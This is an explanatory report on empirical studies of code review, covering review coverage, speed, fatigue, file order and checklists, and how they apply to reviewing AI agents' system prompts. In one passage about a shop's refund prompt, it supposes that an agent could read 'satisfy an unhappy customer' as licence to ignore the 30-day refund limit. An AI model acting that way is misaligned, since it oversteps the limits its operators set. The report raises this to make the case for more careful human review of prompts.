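Components with higher coverage tended to have fewer defects, but the relation was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. Coverage includes changes that a reviewer approved without comment, so the researchers also measured participation, using only components with full coverage. Too few of VTK's components qualified, which left three releases. In all three, components had more defects when more of their changes went through without discussion. The largest estimate was five additional defects, for components of Qt 5.0.0 in which at least 84% of changes were approved only by their own author. The researchers rounded every fraction up to a whole defect, so their estimates are somewhat high.

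These results are correlations. The raw counts, before any adjustment, show how much other differences between components matter:

| Release | Fully reviewed components with a defect after release | Other components with a defect after release |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
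| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

In ITK, the fully reviewed components were almost four times as likely to have a defect as the other 93. Reviewers probably didn't cause this. They had covered 344 of the release's 352 changes, so many of the other components had probably not changed, and unchanged code seldom acquires new defects.

Regression can adjust for such differences only if someone has measured them. Nine defect-prone Qt components that handle serial ports had review coverage of 10% or less. Their developers had started them in an experimental area with lax rules, so the code may have been worse for reasons besides the missing reviews. Some of the least-discussed components only keep older programs working, and the team may have lost interest in them. Neglect could then explain both the lack of discussion and the defects. To separate these causes, a project would have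 to randomly assign changes to thorough or cursory review.

### What happens when the volume doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Total pull requests at the company tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

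The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left a written comment on 39% of pull requests at first and on 21% later. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month and handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment. He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, so reviewers did not neglect AI-written code in particular.

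Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects. McIntosh and colleagues' findings suggest that so many undiscussed changes would lead to more defects, but the company's figures are not enough to confirm this or rule it out.

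Reviewers elsewhere are commenting less too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Since early 2024, people have consistently reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but comments per 1,000 lines have fallen by about half, both on these pull requests and on AI-written ones. Larger changes may account for part of the drop. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so a reviewer who still wrote one comment on a median pull request would leave about 43% fewer comments per line.

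### What to expect when the text is a prompt

All of these figures come from reviews of code. Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown of review comments on prompt changes, so applying these figures to prompts is an inference. The nearest evidence is an industrial study of document inspections, mentioned by Mäntylä and Lassenius, in which only 17% of the faults found would have carried over into the code.

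If reviewers comment most readily on what they can judge without much context, they will mostly comment on wording when they review a prompt. Anyone who reads English can suggest a better phrase, without the programming knowledge needed to criticise C++. In the shop's refund change, a reviewer might prefer "create a ticket" to "open a ticket", or want the two rules in one sentence. Both suggestions can be made from the diff alone. Such comments will probably far outnumber questions about the leftover 60-day promise or the missing ticket tool, which require reading the rest of the prompt.

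Reviewers may also take prompt changes too lightly because the changes are short. Three of the Google developers who found their review comments unhelpful said they had made small configuration changes and thought review mattered less for those. The refund change is three lines long, but it affects every customer who asks for money back.

Comments on wording can still be useful, because the wording of a prompt can affect what the agent does. An edit that both the reviewer and the author consider polish could as easily make the agent worse as better, and they can't be sure which without running the model.

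## How much should be reviewed at once, and how fast?

Programmers are often told to review at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, and no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour. These limits come from a 2006 study at Cisco. Fagan had recommended much slower rates thirty years earlier, and a statistical study from 2009 supports a limit of 200 lines an hour. All of these numbers are for program code and software designs. NASA has studied review size and speed in pages, including pages of prose, and its evidence is mixed.

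### Fagan's rates

Fagan gave managers a table of rates for scheduling inspections of systems programs. The Aetna inspections, the source of his 82% detection rate, went much faster than those rates.

| Lines or statements per hour | Systems programming | Aetna program |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for a design inspection | 100 | 898 |
| Inspecting a design | 130 | 652 |
| Preparing for a code inspection | 125 | 709 |
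| Inspecting code | 150 | 539 |

Fagan describes the Aetna rates as four to six times faster. That roughly fits every row except the first, where the ratio is nine. The most likely reason the Aetna rates are faster is that an insurance company's business program is easier to follow than an operating system.

He called the slower rates conservative and expected each team to replace them with figures from its own projects. So 150 lines an hour is a starting point for a schedule, and reviewers can still find defects at faster rates. Aetna's inspectors covered 539 statements an hour, faster than the Cisco study later recommended, and their two inspections still found most of the known defects.

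### The Cisco study

Smart Bear, which sells a code review tool called Code Collaborator, studied 50 developers at Cisco who used the tool while working on MeetingPlace, an audio and video conferencing system. For ten months they reviewed every change before it entered the shared code, and the tool recorded the size of each review and the time it took. Jason Cohen, Smart Bear's founder, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that these were lightweight reviews of production code, without meetings or printouts.

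Smart Bear's AgileConnection article, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, summarises the results from 2,500 reviews. Defect density fell sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines, so the company called 200 a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. Density also fell as reviewers read faster. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley quotes the full study's finding that 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour had a below-average defect density.

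The tool's own defect records weren't reliable enough, so Smart Bear read the discussions in 300 of the reviews and counted defects by hand. A defect was any code change that would not have happened without the review, so the count presumably includes many readability improvements. On average, reviewers found 32 defects per 1,000 lines, and in 61% of the reviews they found none.

Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the study has no detection rates. A fall in density could mean that reviewers miss more in a large change, or that a large change has fewer defects per line to begin with. Made-up numbers show why the two look alike:

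| | Small change | Large change, reviewers miss more | Large change, fewer defects per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defects present | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Defects found | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| **Detection rate** | 60% | 24% | 60% |
| **Defect density** (found per 1,000 lines) | 30 | 12 | 12 |

Smart Bear had data only on the number of lines and the defects found, so it couldn't tell whether reviewers missed more defects in large changes or those changes had fewer defects per line. Teams should split up large changes in the first case, but splitting gains nothing in the second. The second explanation is realistic because a change of several thousand lines often consists largely of renamed files or generated code. *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) also cites several earlier studies in which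 larger pieces of software had proportionally fewer defects.

Part of the pattern may come from how density is calculated. Density is defects divided by lines, so a graph of density against lines has the number of lines on both axes. Laitenberger and his co-authors advise caution about an older study for this reason. If reviewers found exactly two defects in every change, density would be 20 per 1,000 lines for a 100-line change and 2 for a 1,000-line change. Small changes also produce extreme values by chance. A single defect in a 20-line change gives a density of 50, well above the Cisco average.

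The result for speed has a similar weakness, because finding defects slows a reviewer down. Two reviewers might each need 40 minutes to read 300 lines. One finds nothing, for a rate of 450 lines an hour. The other finds ten defects and spends two minutes writing up each one, which lowers the rate to 300 lines an hour. The second reviewer looks slower and more effective, though both read at the same speed.

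Smart Bear took a low defect density as a good sign in one group of reviews. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added explanatory comments beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects. The company considered whether the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the comments or the comments had lulled the reviewers into agreement. It read 300 of these reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the comments and asking about other parts of the code, and concluded that the authors had caught the mistakes. Conley found the other explanation more convincing and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines, which the study doesn't report.

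The study also had no control group, and Smart Bear had a commercial interest in showing that lightweight review works. The study's line limits may still be sensible, since few people can carefully read 2,000 lines of unfamiliar code in one sitting. But the data don't show a sharp boundary at 200 or 400 lines, so a team has little reason to reject a 450-line change just because it exceeds the limit.

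### Better evidence that speed matters

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) used better data, from the Personal Software Process. In this training programme, developers write a series of small programs and log their time, the size of each program and every defect. They review their own designs and code before compiling and testing. Because they also log the defects found later, researchers can estimate each review's detection rate.

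The two data sets covered 371 and 246 programs. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) used regression to adjust for other factors, including the developer's ability. Without this adjustment, slow reading could look effective only because the best developers read slowly. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005), an earlier analysis of similar data, found that ability significantly affects quality but years of experience do not. Kemerer and Paulk also used mixed models, a form of regression that accounts for the same person having written several of the programs.

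Review speed still made a significant difference after these adjustments. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviews caught more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs. In *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), a later study of data from the same kind of course, reviews caught 53% of the defects introduced during design, a somewhat lower rate.

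These are detection rates, so the main objection to the Cisco study doesn't apply to them. But the developers chose their own speeds, and finding defects may have slowed them down here too. They were also checking small programs they had just written. Someone reviewing a colleague's prompt starts out knowing less about what the author meant, but may notice what the author has stopped seeing.

Laitenberger and colleagues analysed 340 reviews of documents and code at a Lucent centre in Nuremberg that develops optical networks. Of these, 145 were of specifications, 94 of designs and 101 of code. They estimated how strongly the number of defects found depended on the size of the material and on the total time reviewers spent preparing. To make the two effects comparable, they expressed each in standard deviations, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies.

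| Effect on the number of defects found | Specifications | Designs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Size, including its effect through preparation time | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Preparation time affected the number of defects found much more than size did for specifications and code, and about as much as size did for designs. Longer specifications got only slightly more preparation (an effect of 0.17), and for all three kinds of material the extra time levelled off as size increased, so reviewers tended to spend less time on each page of a long document. More preparation also had diminishing returns, so doubling the hours didn't double the defects found. The total number of defects present was unknown, but the results suggest that a long text is risky mainly because people don't give it enough time.

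### NASA's rules, in pages

Pages are a better unit than lines for measuring prose, because a line in a text file can hold one word or a whole paragraph. In *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, the study of JPL's inspections, a typical page had 38 single-spaced lines. The more pages an inspection covered, the fewer defects it found per page. The graph behind this result has the same flaw as Cisco's, because the number of pages is used in both axes. JPL advised moderators to cover no more than 40 pages in a two-hour meeting.

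In the early 1990s NASA turned such data into rules of thumb for the whole agency. *Inspections for Systems and Software* (Mastrofini, Diep and colleagues, 2011) lists them as four to six inspectors, 10 to 30 pages for requirements documents, 20 to 40 pages for test plans, and meetings of no more than two hours. The page ranges have a minimum because people who see too little of a document at once may miss how its parts relate.

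*Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) checked these rules against records of 2,529 inspections from 81 NASA projects. Many of the records were incomplete, and only 627 included a usable page rate (pages covered per hour of meeting).

| Rule | Inspections that followed it | Average defects found | Inspections that did not | Average defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
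| Team size | 276 | 14.0 | 445 | 7.0 |
| Page rate, all years | 138 | 13.8 | 489 | 6.5 |
| Page rate, before 1995 | 115 | 15.6 | 355 | 7.4 |
| Page rate, 1995 and later | 23 | 4.4 | 134 | 4.1 |
| Meeting length | 644 | 7.1 | 36 | 23.6 |

Teams of the recommended size found twice as many defects in total, but fewer per page and fewer per hour of work. They had probably been inspecting longer documents, so the higher total is weak evidence for the rule on team size.

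Inspections at the recommended page rate found more defects per page but took more hours per defect. However, the whole advantage in total defects comes from records before 1995. From 1995 on, the difference is tiny and not statistically significant, though only 23 of these later inspections kept to the recommended rate.

Reviewers found over three times as many defects in meetings of more than two hours as in shorter ones, the opposite of what the rule predicts. This is weak evidence of how long people can concentrate, since a longer meeting has more time to find defects and probably covers more material. Some of the records were also wrong, because certain NASA centres had multiplied a meeting's length by the number of people present and others had apparently added several sessions together. Shull and Seaman corrected the first problem and left out meetings recorded as longer than four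 hours.

NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (2013) suggests starting limits of 15 pages an hour for plans and software requirements, 20 for designs and test documents, and 10 for code, and warns that faster rates "dramatically" reduce detection. For recent projects, it cites *Analyzing inspection data for heuristic effectiveness* (Shull, Seaman and Diep, 2012). But that paper found that following most of the rules made no significant difference to effectiveness or efficiency. Page rate could be an exception, but the 2008 figures for recent projects give little reason to think so. Another analysis of the NASA records, *Evaluating Heuristics for Planning Effective and Efficient Inspections*, supports raising the recommended page rate. It also concludes that planners have to choose between finding more defects and spending less time on each, as there may be no good compromise.

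### How long a prompt would take

Nobody seems to have measured how reading speed affects defect detection in prompts, so applying any of these rates to a prompt is an extrapolation. The rates also give very different results. The table below uses the sizes given earlier for the three coding agents' system prompts, assuming six characters per word and 500 words per page.

| Hours for one reading | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
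|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 1,490 | 298 | 245 |
| Words, approximately | 13,000 | 3,700 | 4,500 |
| At 150 lines an hour (Fagan, inspecting code) | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| At 200 lines an hour (Kemerer and Paulk) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| At 500 lines an hour (Cisco, upper limit) | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| At 15 pages an hour (NASA, requirements) | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Reviewing Claude Code's prompt would take about ten hours at the slowest rate and less than two at the fastest. Ten hours would fill five of Fagan's two-hour meetings, and he allowed at most two a day. Each inspector would also need about 12 hours to prepare, so a team of four would spend about 87 hours in total before anyone corrected a defect.

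Ten hours is probably too long for a single reading. Claude Code's prompt averages fewer than nine words a line, so 150 lines an hour is about 22 words a minute. That pace may suit operating system code, where each line can change the machine's state, but most English sentences don't need to be read so slowly.

NASA's rate for requirements is a better guide because it was meant for documents. It works out at about 125 words a minute, roughly half a reading speed of 250 words a minute. But it is the pace of a meeting whose members have already studied the document alone. A single reviewer who has never seen the prompt should allow more than 1.7 hours. Three or four hours seems reasonable for a first careful review, though this is a judgement that no experiment has tested.

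Prose can be hard to review even when it is easy to read. *Full Life-Cycle Defect Management Assessment* (Shull, Feldman and colleagues, 2007) reports data from one NASA source in which people took longer to find and fix each defect in requirements and designs than in code. At JPL, however, the time per defect didn't differ significantly between types of document.

### Why a small change can need a long review

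Prompt changes are usually too small for the standard advice on size to apply. At Fagan's 150 lines an hour, a reviewer would spend 72 seconds on the shop's three-line refund change.

In 72 seconds the reviewer can check the spelling and see whether the new rule makes sense. Checking whether it fits the rest of the prompt takes longer, because the passages it affects could be anywhere. When a programmer changes a function, a code editor can usually list every place that uses it. Related instructions in a prompt have no such link and may not share a single word. A search for "refund" would find the leftover 60-day promise but miss a line such as "Always do what it takes to satisfy an unhappy customer", which an agent could interpret as permission to ignore the 30-day limit.

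The reviewer therefore has to read the rest of the prompt or already know it well. If the shop's prompt were as long as Claude Code's, the change would affect 0.2% of the lines but could still require hours of reading. Fagan's 5% rule for repeating an inspection would not help, because it depends on the size of the change. For modified code, he advised managers to schedule time using both his rates and their own judgement.

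Dividing a long prompt into pieces would satisfy the Cisco limits but make this problem worse. Suppose a team splits 1,490 lines into pieces of 200 and gives each piece to a different person. If two conflicting instructions are placed at random, the chance that the same reviewer sees both is only about 13%. NASA's lower limit on pages addresses the same danger.

Some changes can be reviewed without rereading the whole prompt. Correcting an installation command affects little else, and a reviewer can test the command by running it. Changes to what the agent may do, or to which rule takes priority, are more likely to affect distant passages. A person who reviewed the whole prompt last week can check a change faster than a newcomer, though people may remember a text less accurately than they think.

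Most repository instruction files are short enough to reread in full for every change. A file of 535 words, at the upper end of the typical lengths, takes about four minutes at NASA's rate. At the same rate, rereading a 13,000-word prompt for each of ten changes a month would take more than 17 hours. Few teams are likely to spend that much time, so their reviewers will probably read only the diff.

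## What limits a reviewer's attention?

Even a reviewer who sets aside the hours to read a whole prompt probably won't read every part equally well. People tire, can hold only a few things in mind at once, and tend to pay the most attention to whatever comes first. Researchers have studied all three limits in code reviewers, but apparently not in prompt reviewers.

### How long people can concentrate

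Fagan limited meetings to two hours because most teams found fewer defects beyond that point, but recovered after doing something else for a while. He gave no data for this, and NASA's records of meeting lengths are inconclusive.

Programmers today often hear a stricter rule, to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. The limits from the Cisco study give nearly the same figure, because reading 400 lines at 300 to 500 lines an hour takes 48 to 80 minutes. Anyone who keeps to both limits will finish in that time, whether or not they are tired. The rule may still be sound, but its agreement with the Cisco limits is not evidence that people tire after an hour.

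*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) provides the most direct evidence, although its experiment was mainly about something else. Fifty people, nearly all professional developers, reviewed three changes to the text editor jEdit, starting with a small one and then moving to two large ones in random order. The researchers had planted extra defects in each change.

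| | First large change | Second large change |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 30.0 minutes | 20.7 minutes |
| Average number of defects found | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Defects per hour, from these averages | 7.4 | 8.6 |

People spent about a third less time on the second large change and found a fifth fewer defects. But they didn't find defects more slowly, so they seem to have stopped sooner rather than worked less well. One of the large changes had two function calls with their arguments in the wrong order. The 25 people who reviewed this change before the other large one caught 17 of a possible 50 of these defects, and the 25 who reviewed it after caught 18.

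Growing familiarity with jEdit may have hidden some tiredness. The figures also leave out 37 people who gave up during the large changes, some of whom may have been the most tired. The three reviews took only about an hour in total, so the experiment didn't test the effect of reviewing for two or three hours.

How tired people felt beforehand and how long they had already worked that day barely correlated with the number of defects they found. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, recorded the same two factors for 85 developers and found no significant effect of either. Interruptions were associated with fewer defects found, but in only one of their four analyses. Two hours is a sensible limit based on Fagan's experience, and these experiments give no reason to prefer 60 or 90 minutes.

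### What a reviewer can hold in mind

Working memory holds information while a person is using it, such as the start of a long sentence while they read the end. Reviewers need it most for delocalised defects, which are visible only when they compare two or more distant parts of a text. The small jEdit change contained one. A function took a column's old position followed by its new one, but the code that called it passed them in reverse order.

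Baum's team gave 45 of the participants a memory test in which they remembered a series of letters while doing sums. People with higher scores tended to find more delocalised defects, with a Kendall correlation of 0.24. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 62% of pairs of participants, the one with the higher score also found more of these defects, compared with 50% by chance. For all other defects the correlation was −0.01, which is practically zero.

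The effect is modest, and only six of the 22 defects were delocalised. Finding them correlated more strongly with time spent reviewing (0.44). In the researchers' regression, ten more points on the 50-point memory test or 40 more minutes of reviewing was associated with finding about 0.9 more delocalised defects. Unlike memory, reviewing time is something a team can increase. However, some of the correlation may exist because finding defects makes reviews take longer, as with the Cisco figures on speed.

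The experiment also confirmed that people find a smaller share of the defects in a large change (35%) than in a small one (59%). Some of that gap could come from the particular defects in each change, so the researchers compared results for reversed arguments, a type of defect that appeared in both. Reviewers found 35% of these in the large change and 76% in the small one.

The researchers found no reliable sign that large changes hurt people with low memory scores the most, as we would expect if overloaded memory were the explanation. Reviewing speed may explain more. On average, people covered the small change at about 220 lines an hour and the large one with the reversed arguments at more than 1,200. Much of that large change was code that had only moved, which is quick to read, but they may also have skimmed the rest.

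Baum and his colleagues expected reviewers to do better if related parts of a change stood next to each other, because they would have less to remember. In one comparison, 18 people reviewed one change in a good order and another in a bad one. They found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. The other comparisons were even less clear. The experiment is therefore weak support for grouping related instructions in a prompt, though doing so is probably worthwhile because it takes little effort.

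### Why the first file gets more attention

GitHub and similar tools list the changed files alphabetically, so when a reviewer is likely to reach a file depends on its name. In slides summarising earlier research, Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file listed in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves were to the next file on the list.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Files further down a pull request's alphabetical list received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the size of each file's changes, the number of people commenting, and whether the file contained tests. This alone doesn't show that reviewers miss more defects in later files, because files early in the alphabet may differ in other ways that attract comments.

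The researchers ran an experiment with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Everyone reviewed the same five short files, about 250 lines in all, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. For about half of the participants, the researchers renamed the files so that the first and last swapped places. One defect was in a discount rule that should have given 10% off to customers at levels 2 to 4 but left out level 2. The other was a missing `break`, the instruction that ends one case in a list of alternatives, so British orders also incurred a surcharge meant for other countries.

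| | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount defect | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount defect is statistically significant. The difference for the missing `break` is in the same direction, but it is smaller and could be due to chance. Participants also had the first file on screen longer than the last, for an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1.

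The paper reports the main result as 64% lower odds, which is easy to misread as a 64% lower detection rate. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who missed it. The detection rate fell from 61% to 36%, a drop of about two fifths.

Nearly three quarters of the participants thought the position of the discount defect hadn't affected whether they found it. Most of them may have been right, because a gap in detection of 25 percentage points could arise if position decided the outcome for only one reviewer in four. Fregnan and colleagues instead see the answers as a mismatch between what developers believe and what happens.

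Rahman, Codabux and Roy, of the University of Saskatchewan, have since published two separate studies of file order, both drawing on 182 open-source projects. For *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), they surveyed 1,355 developers. Of those who gave an opinion, only 10.2% considered alphabetical order optimal and 53.9% considered it suboptimal. The paper reports that 63.9% were concerned or uncertain that the order might make them miss bugs, but most of them had answered "maybe" when asked if it ever had, and only about 8% of respondents said yes. In the results, 57.6% of reviewers use some other order, though the abstract gives this figure as the share who find alphabetical order disruptive and tiring. The survey shows that many developers dislike the default, but it can't show whether they miss more defects because of it.

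In the other study, *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for missed defects in the history of 330,343 pull requests. For each file, they checked the next pull request that changed it. If a commit that changed the file had a message containing a word such as "fix" or "error", they assumed the earlier review had missed a bug. By this measure, the share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth.

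This is very weak evidence that position matters. The overall difference is tiny (0.044 standard deviations), and the measure finds a missed bug in more than half of all files, so it must be counting many ordinary edits. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the comparison also partly reflects size. The result for comments is clearer, since each additional file in a pull request lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%, which compounds to about 60% for ten more files.

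### What an earlier comment does

Reviewers can usually see their colleagues' earlier comments. A comment about one defect might make the next reviewer look for more of the same kind and overlook others. Psychologists call this availability bias, the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. In a separate test, Spadini and colleagues briefly showed their participants words containing the letter T, then asked whether more English words contain T or some other letter. About 70% leaned towards T, so developers have this bias too.

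In the main experiment, each developer reviewed one of two code changes, each with two defects of one type and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar defects. In one change, the comment was about a missing check for an empty value, which reviewers seldom look for. In the other, it was about a corner case, an unusual input that the code handled wrongly.

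| | Saw the comment | Saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| **Comment about a missing check** | | |
| Found the other missing check | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Found the different defect | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| **Comment about a corner case** | | |
| Found the other corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Found the different defect | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment about the missing check helped a great deal, and its effect was the only statistically significant difference of the four. The researchers conclude that comments remind people of defects they would otherwise forget, without making them overlook others.

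The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. In both changes, people who saw a comment found the different defect less often than people who didn't (63% vs. 71% overall). The difference could easily be chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate loss. The benefit is still large enough that it's reasonable to let reviewers see each other's comments, at least those written by people, since automated comments may have other effects.

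The most useful comment on a prompt would probably be about something reviewers seldom check. If one reviewer of the shop's refund change asks whether the agent has a tool for opening tickets, the next may check whether it has the tools that other instructions assume. This is an inference from the result for the missing check.

### Reading a long prompt from top to bottom

Claude Code's system prompt has 1,490 lines, about six times as many as the code in the file-position experiment. A reviewer who reads it from top to bottom will probably spend less time on the last sections and find fewer of their defects. This is an inference, because the experiment used separate code files and a prompt is often one continuous text. If authors tend to add new rules at the end, the newest text will get the least attention.

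A careful first review of a prompt this long might take three or four hours, as estimated earlier, so Fagan's limit would divide it into at least two sittings. The break should help with tiredness, but the reviewer will come back remembering less of the first half. This makes it harder to notice conflicting rules, which are delocalised defects. If one section requires the TodoWrite tool and another forbids it, the reviewer has to remember the first rule when they reach the second. Listing every "always" and "never" with its line number would make this depend less on memory. This suggestion follows from the jEdit results, but nobody appears to have tested it on prompts.

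Two reviewers can also start in different places. Suppose they work independently, and each has a 61% chance of finding a defect in the part they read first and a 36% chance in the part they read last, as with the discount defect.

| Chance that at least one reviewer finds the defect | Both start at the top | One starts at the top, one at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in the opening section | 85% | 75% |
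| Defect in the closing section | 59% | 75% |
| **Average** | **72%** | **75%** |

On these assumptions, having the two reviewers start at different points barely raises the average chance of finding a defect, but that chance no longer drops at the end. It does drop in the opening section, so a team whose most important rules come first may prefer to have both reviewers start there. Reading order also had mixed effects in an earlier experiment that Spadini and colleagues describe. Developers who read the tests before the program found more defects in the tests and as many in the program, but noticed fewer maintainability problems in the program.

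Starting halfway down and returning to the top after the last line could also help by bringing some conflicting rules closer together. If the rules are at lines 100 and 1,400, someone who reads from the top meets them 1,300 lines apart, while someone who starts at line 745 meets them only 190 lines apart. For rules at lines 700 and 800, starting at the top gives the shorter gap. If one reviewer starts at the top and another starts halfway down, every pair of rules is at most half the prompt apart in at least one of their readings. A shorter gap plausibly makes a conflict easier to notice, but this is unproven, since the jEdit experiment on ordering was inconclusive.

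A reviewer who starts in the middle of a prompt may misunderstand rules that rely on earlier definitions. Skimming the whole prompt first should help. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes two eye-tracking studies in which programmers who spent longer skimming all the code before examining its details found defects faster. The programmers chose how long to skim, so the better ones may simply have had this habit.

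## Do checklists help reviewers find more?

Two large experiments on code found no clear benefit from checklists. Fagan thought in 1976 that a list of things to look for might help reviewers who tire, skim or forget. He wrote that people "have to be taught or prompted to find errors effectively", and checklists have been part of formal inspection ever since. A different method, in which each reviewer follows a procedure aimed at one class of defect, has had more encouraging results, but an independent team failed to reproduce them.

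### Turning past failures into questions

Fagan suggests making a first checklist by inspecting a representative piece of design or code and sorting the errors by type, origin and cause. The reviewer writing the list also notes the clues that revealed the errors, and adds to the list as later inspections turn up new ones. A good checklist therefore shows what a particular team tends to get wrong, with common and expensive errors first.

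Fagan's sample lists include these questions:

- "Are all constants defined?"
- "If a keyword has many unique values, are they all checked?"
- "Is correct condition tested?" (Fagan's example is a program that tests for X = ON when it should test for X = OFF.)

The second question would also suit a prompt. If the shop's prompt sorted complaints into late, damaged and unwanted goods, a reviewer could check that it had instructions for all three.

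Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, describe several known weaknesses of checklists. Some questions, such as whether the document is correct, are too general to help. A list based on past defects can also draw attention away from new kinds of defects. It is often unclear whether reviewers should search the whole text once for each question, or read it once and answer all the questions afterward.

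A reviewer can hardly search a long prompt once for every question on a checklist. Akinola and Osofisan recommend at most about 25 questions. Reading Claude Code's system prompt once takes 1.7 hours at NASA's rate for requirements, so 25 readings would take about 43 hours. Most reviewers will read the prompt once and answer from memory, although the checklist was meant to reduce how much they had to remember.

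### Two large experiments on code

In Hatton's experiment with the 62-line program, the 106 engineers with a checklist found an average of 13.97 faults, and the 132 without one found an average of 13.40.

The preprint gives a z value of 0.055 for this difference. A z value is a difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, and it usually has to reach about 1.96 to count as statistically significant. The printed value seems to be a mistake, because Hatton's own figures give about 0.85. That is still not significant, but it leaves more room for a small effect. The plausible range runs from about 0.7 fewer faults found with a checklist to 1.9 more, out of about 26. So the checklist may have helped people find one more fault, but almost certainly not five more. A checklist might help more when the text is too long to keep in mind.

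In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether checklists help reviewers find security vulnerabilities. Their 150 participants, mostly software engineers, reviewed 160 lines of Java code for registering users of a web service, in which the researchers had planted two vulnerabilities. The code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file if a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break.

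Four groups reviewed the same code. One received no special instructions. The other three were told that the researchers were interested in security problems. One of these three also got a general checklist of 22 questions, taken from a widely used list of 78. Another got a checklist of seven questions tailored to the code, which covered both of its vulnerabilities.

| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
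|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues report that reviewers told to look for security problems were eight times likelier to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Across the two vulnerabilities combined, the detection rate rose from 12% to 54%. That is about four and a half times as high, still a very large effect for one added instruction.

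Neither checklist produced a significant further gain, but the groups were small. For MD5, using the tailored checklist instead of the plain instruction could plausibly have changed the result by anything from a loss of 13 percentage points to a gain of 28. The experiment rules out an effect as large as that of the instruction itself, but a well-made list could still help modestly.

The participants' explanations suggest why the instruction mattered so much. Those who had no special instructions and missed the logged password most often said they had been concentrating on something else, such as readability. Those who were looking for security problems and still missed MD5 mostly said they lacked the knowledge. A checklist can remind someone to check how a program protects passwords, but that doesn't help someone who believes MD5 is safe, as one participant with a checklist did. The checklist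 did help another participant, who noticed the logged password only after reading the relevant question and going back to the code. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 found it helpful, though ten said they could find the vulnerabilities without it.

The experiment could not show whether focusing on security makes reviewers miss other problems, because the researchers had removed every other problem they knew of from the code. In ordinary code, or in a prompt, a reviewer concentrating on security may overlook a contradiction they would otherwise have noticed.

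### Results from students and novices

The favourable results for checklists come mostly from experiments with students. Braz and colleagues cite an experiment by Rong and others in which checklists helped students work through code reviews. In another, by Oladele and Adedayo, undergraduates with a checklist found more problems than those without one and raised half as many false alarms. Students may benefit more than professionals because they haven't yet learned from experience what to check, though neither experiment seems to have compared the two groups.

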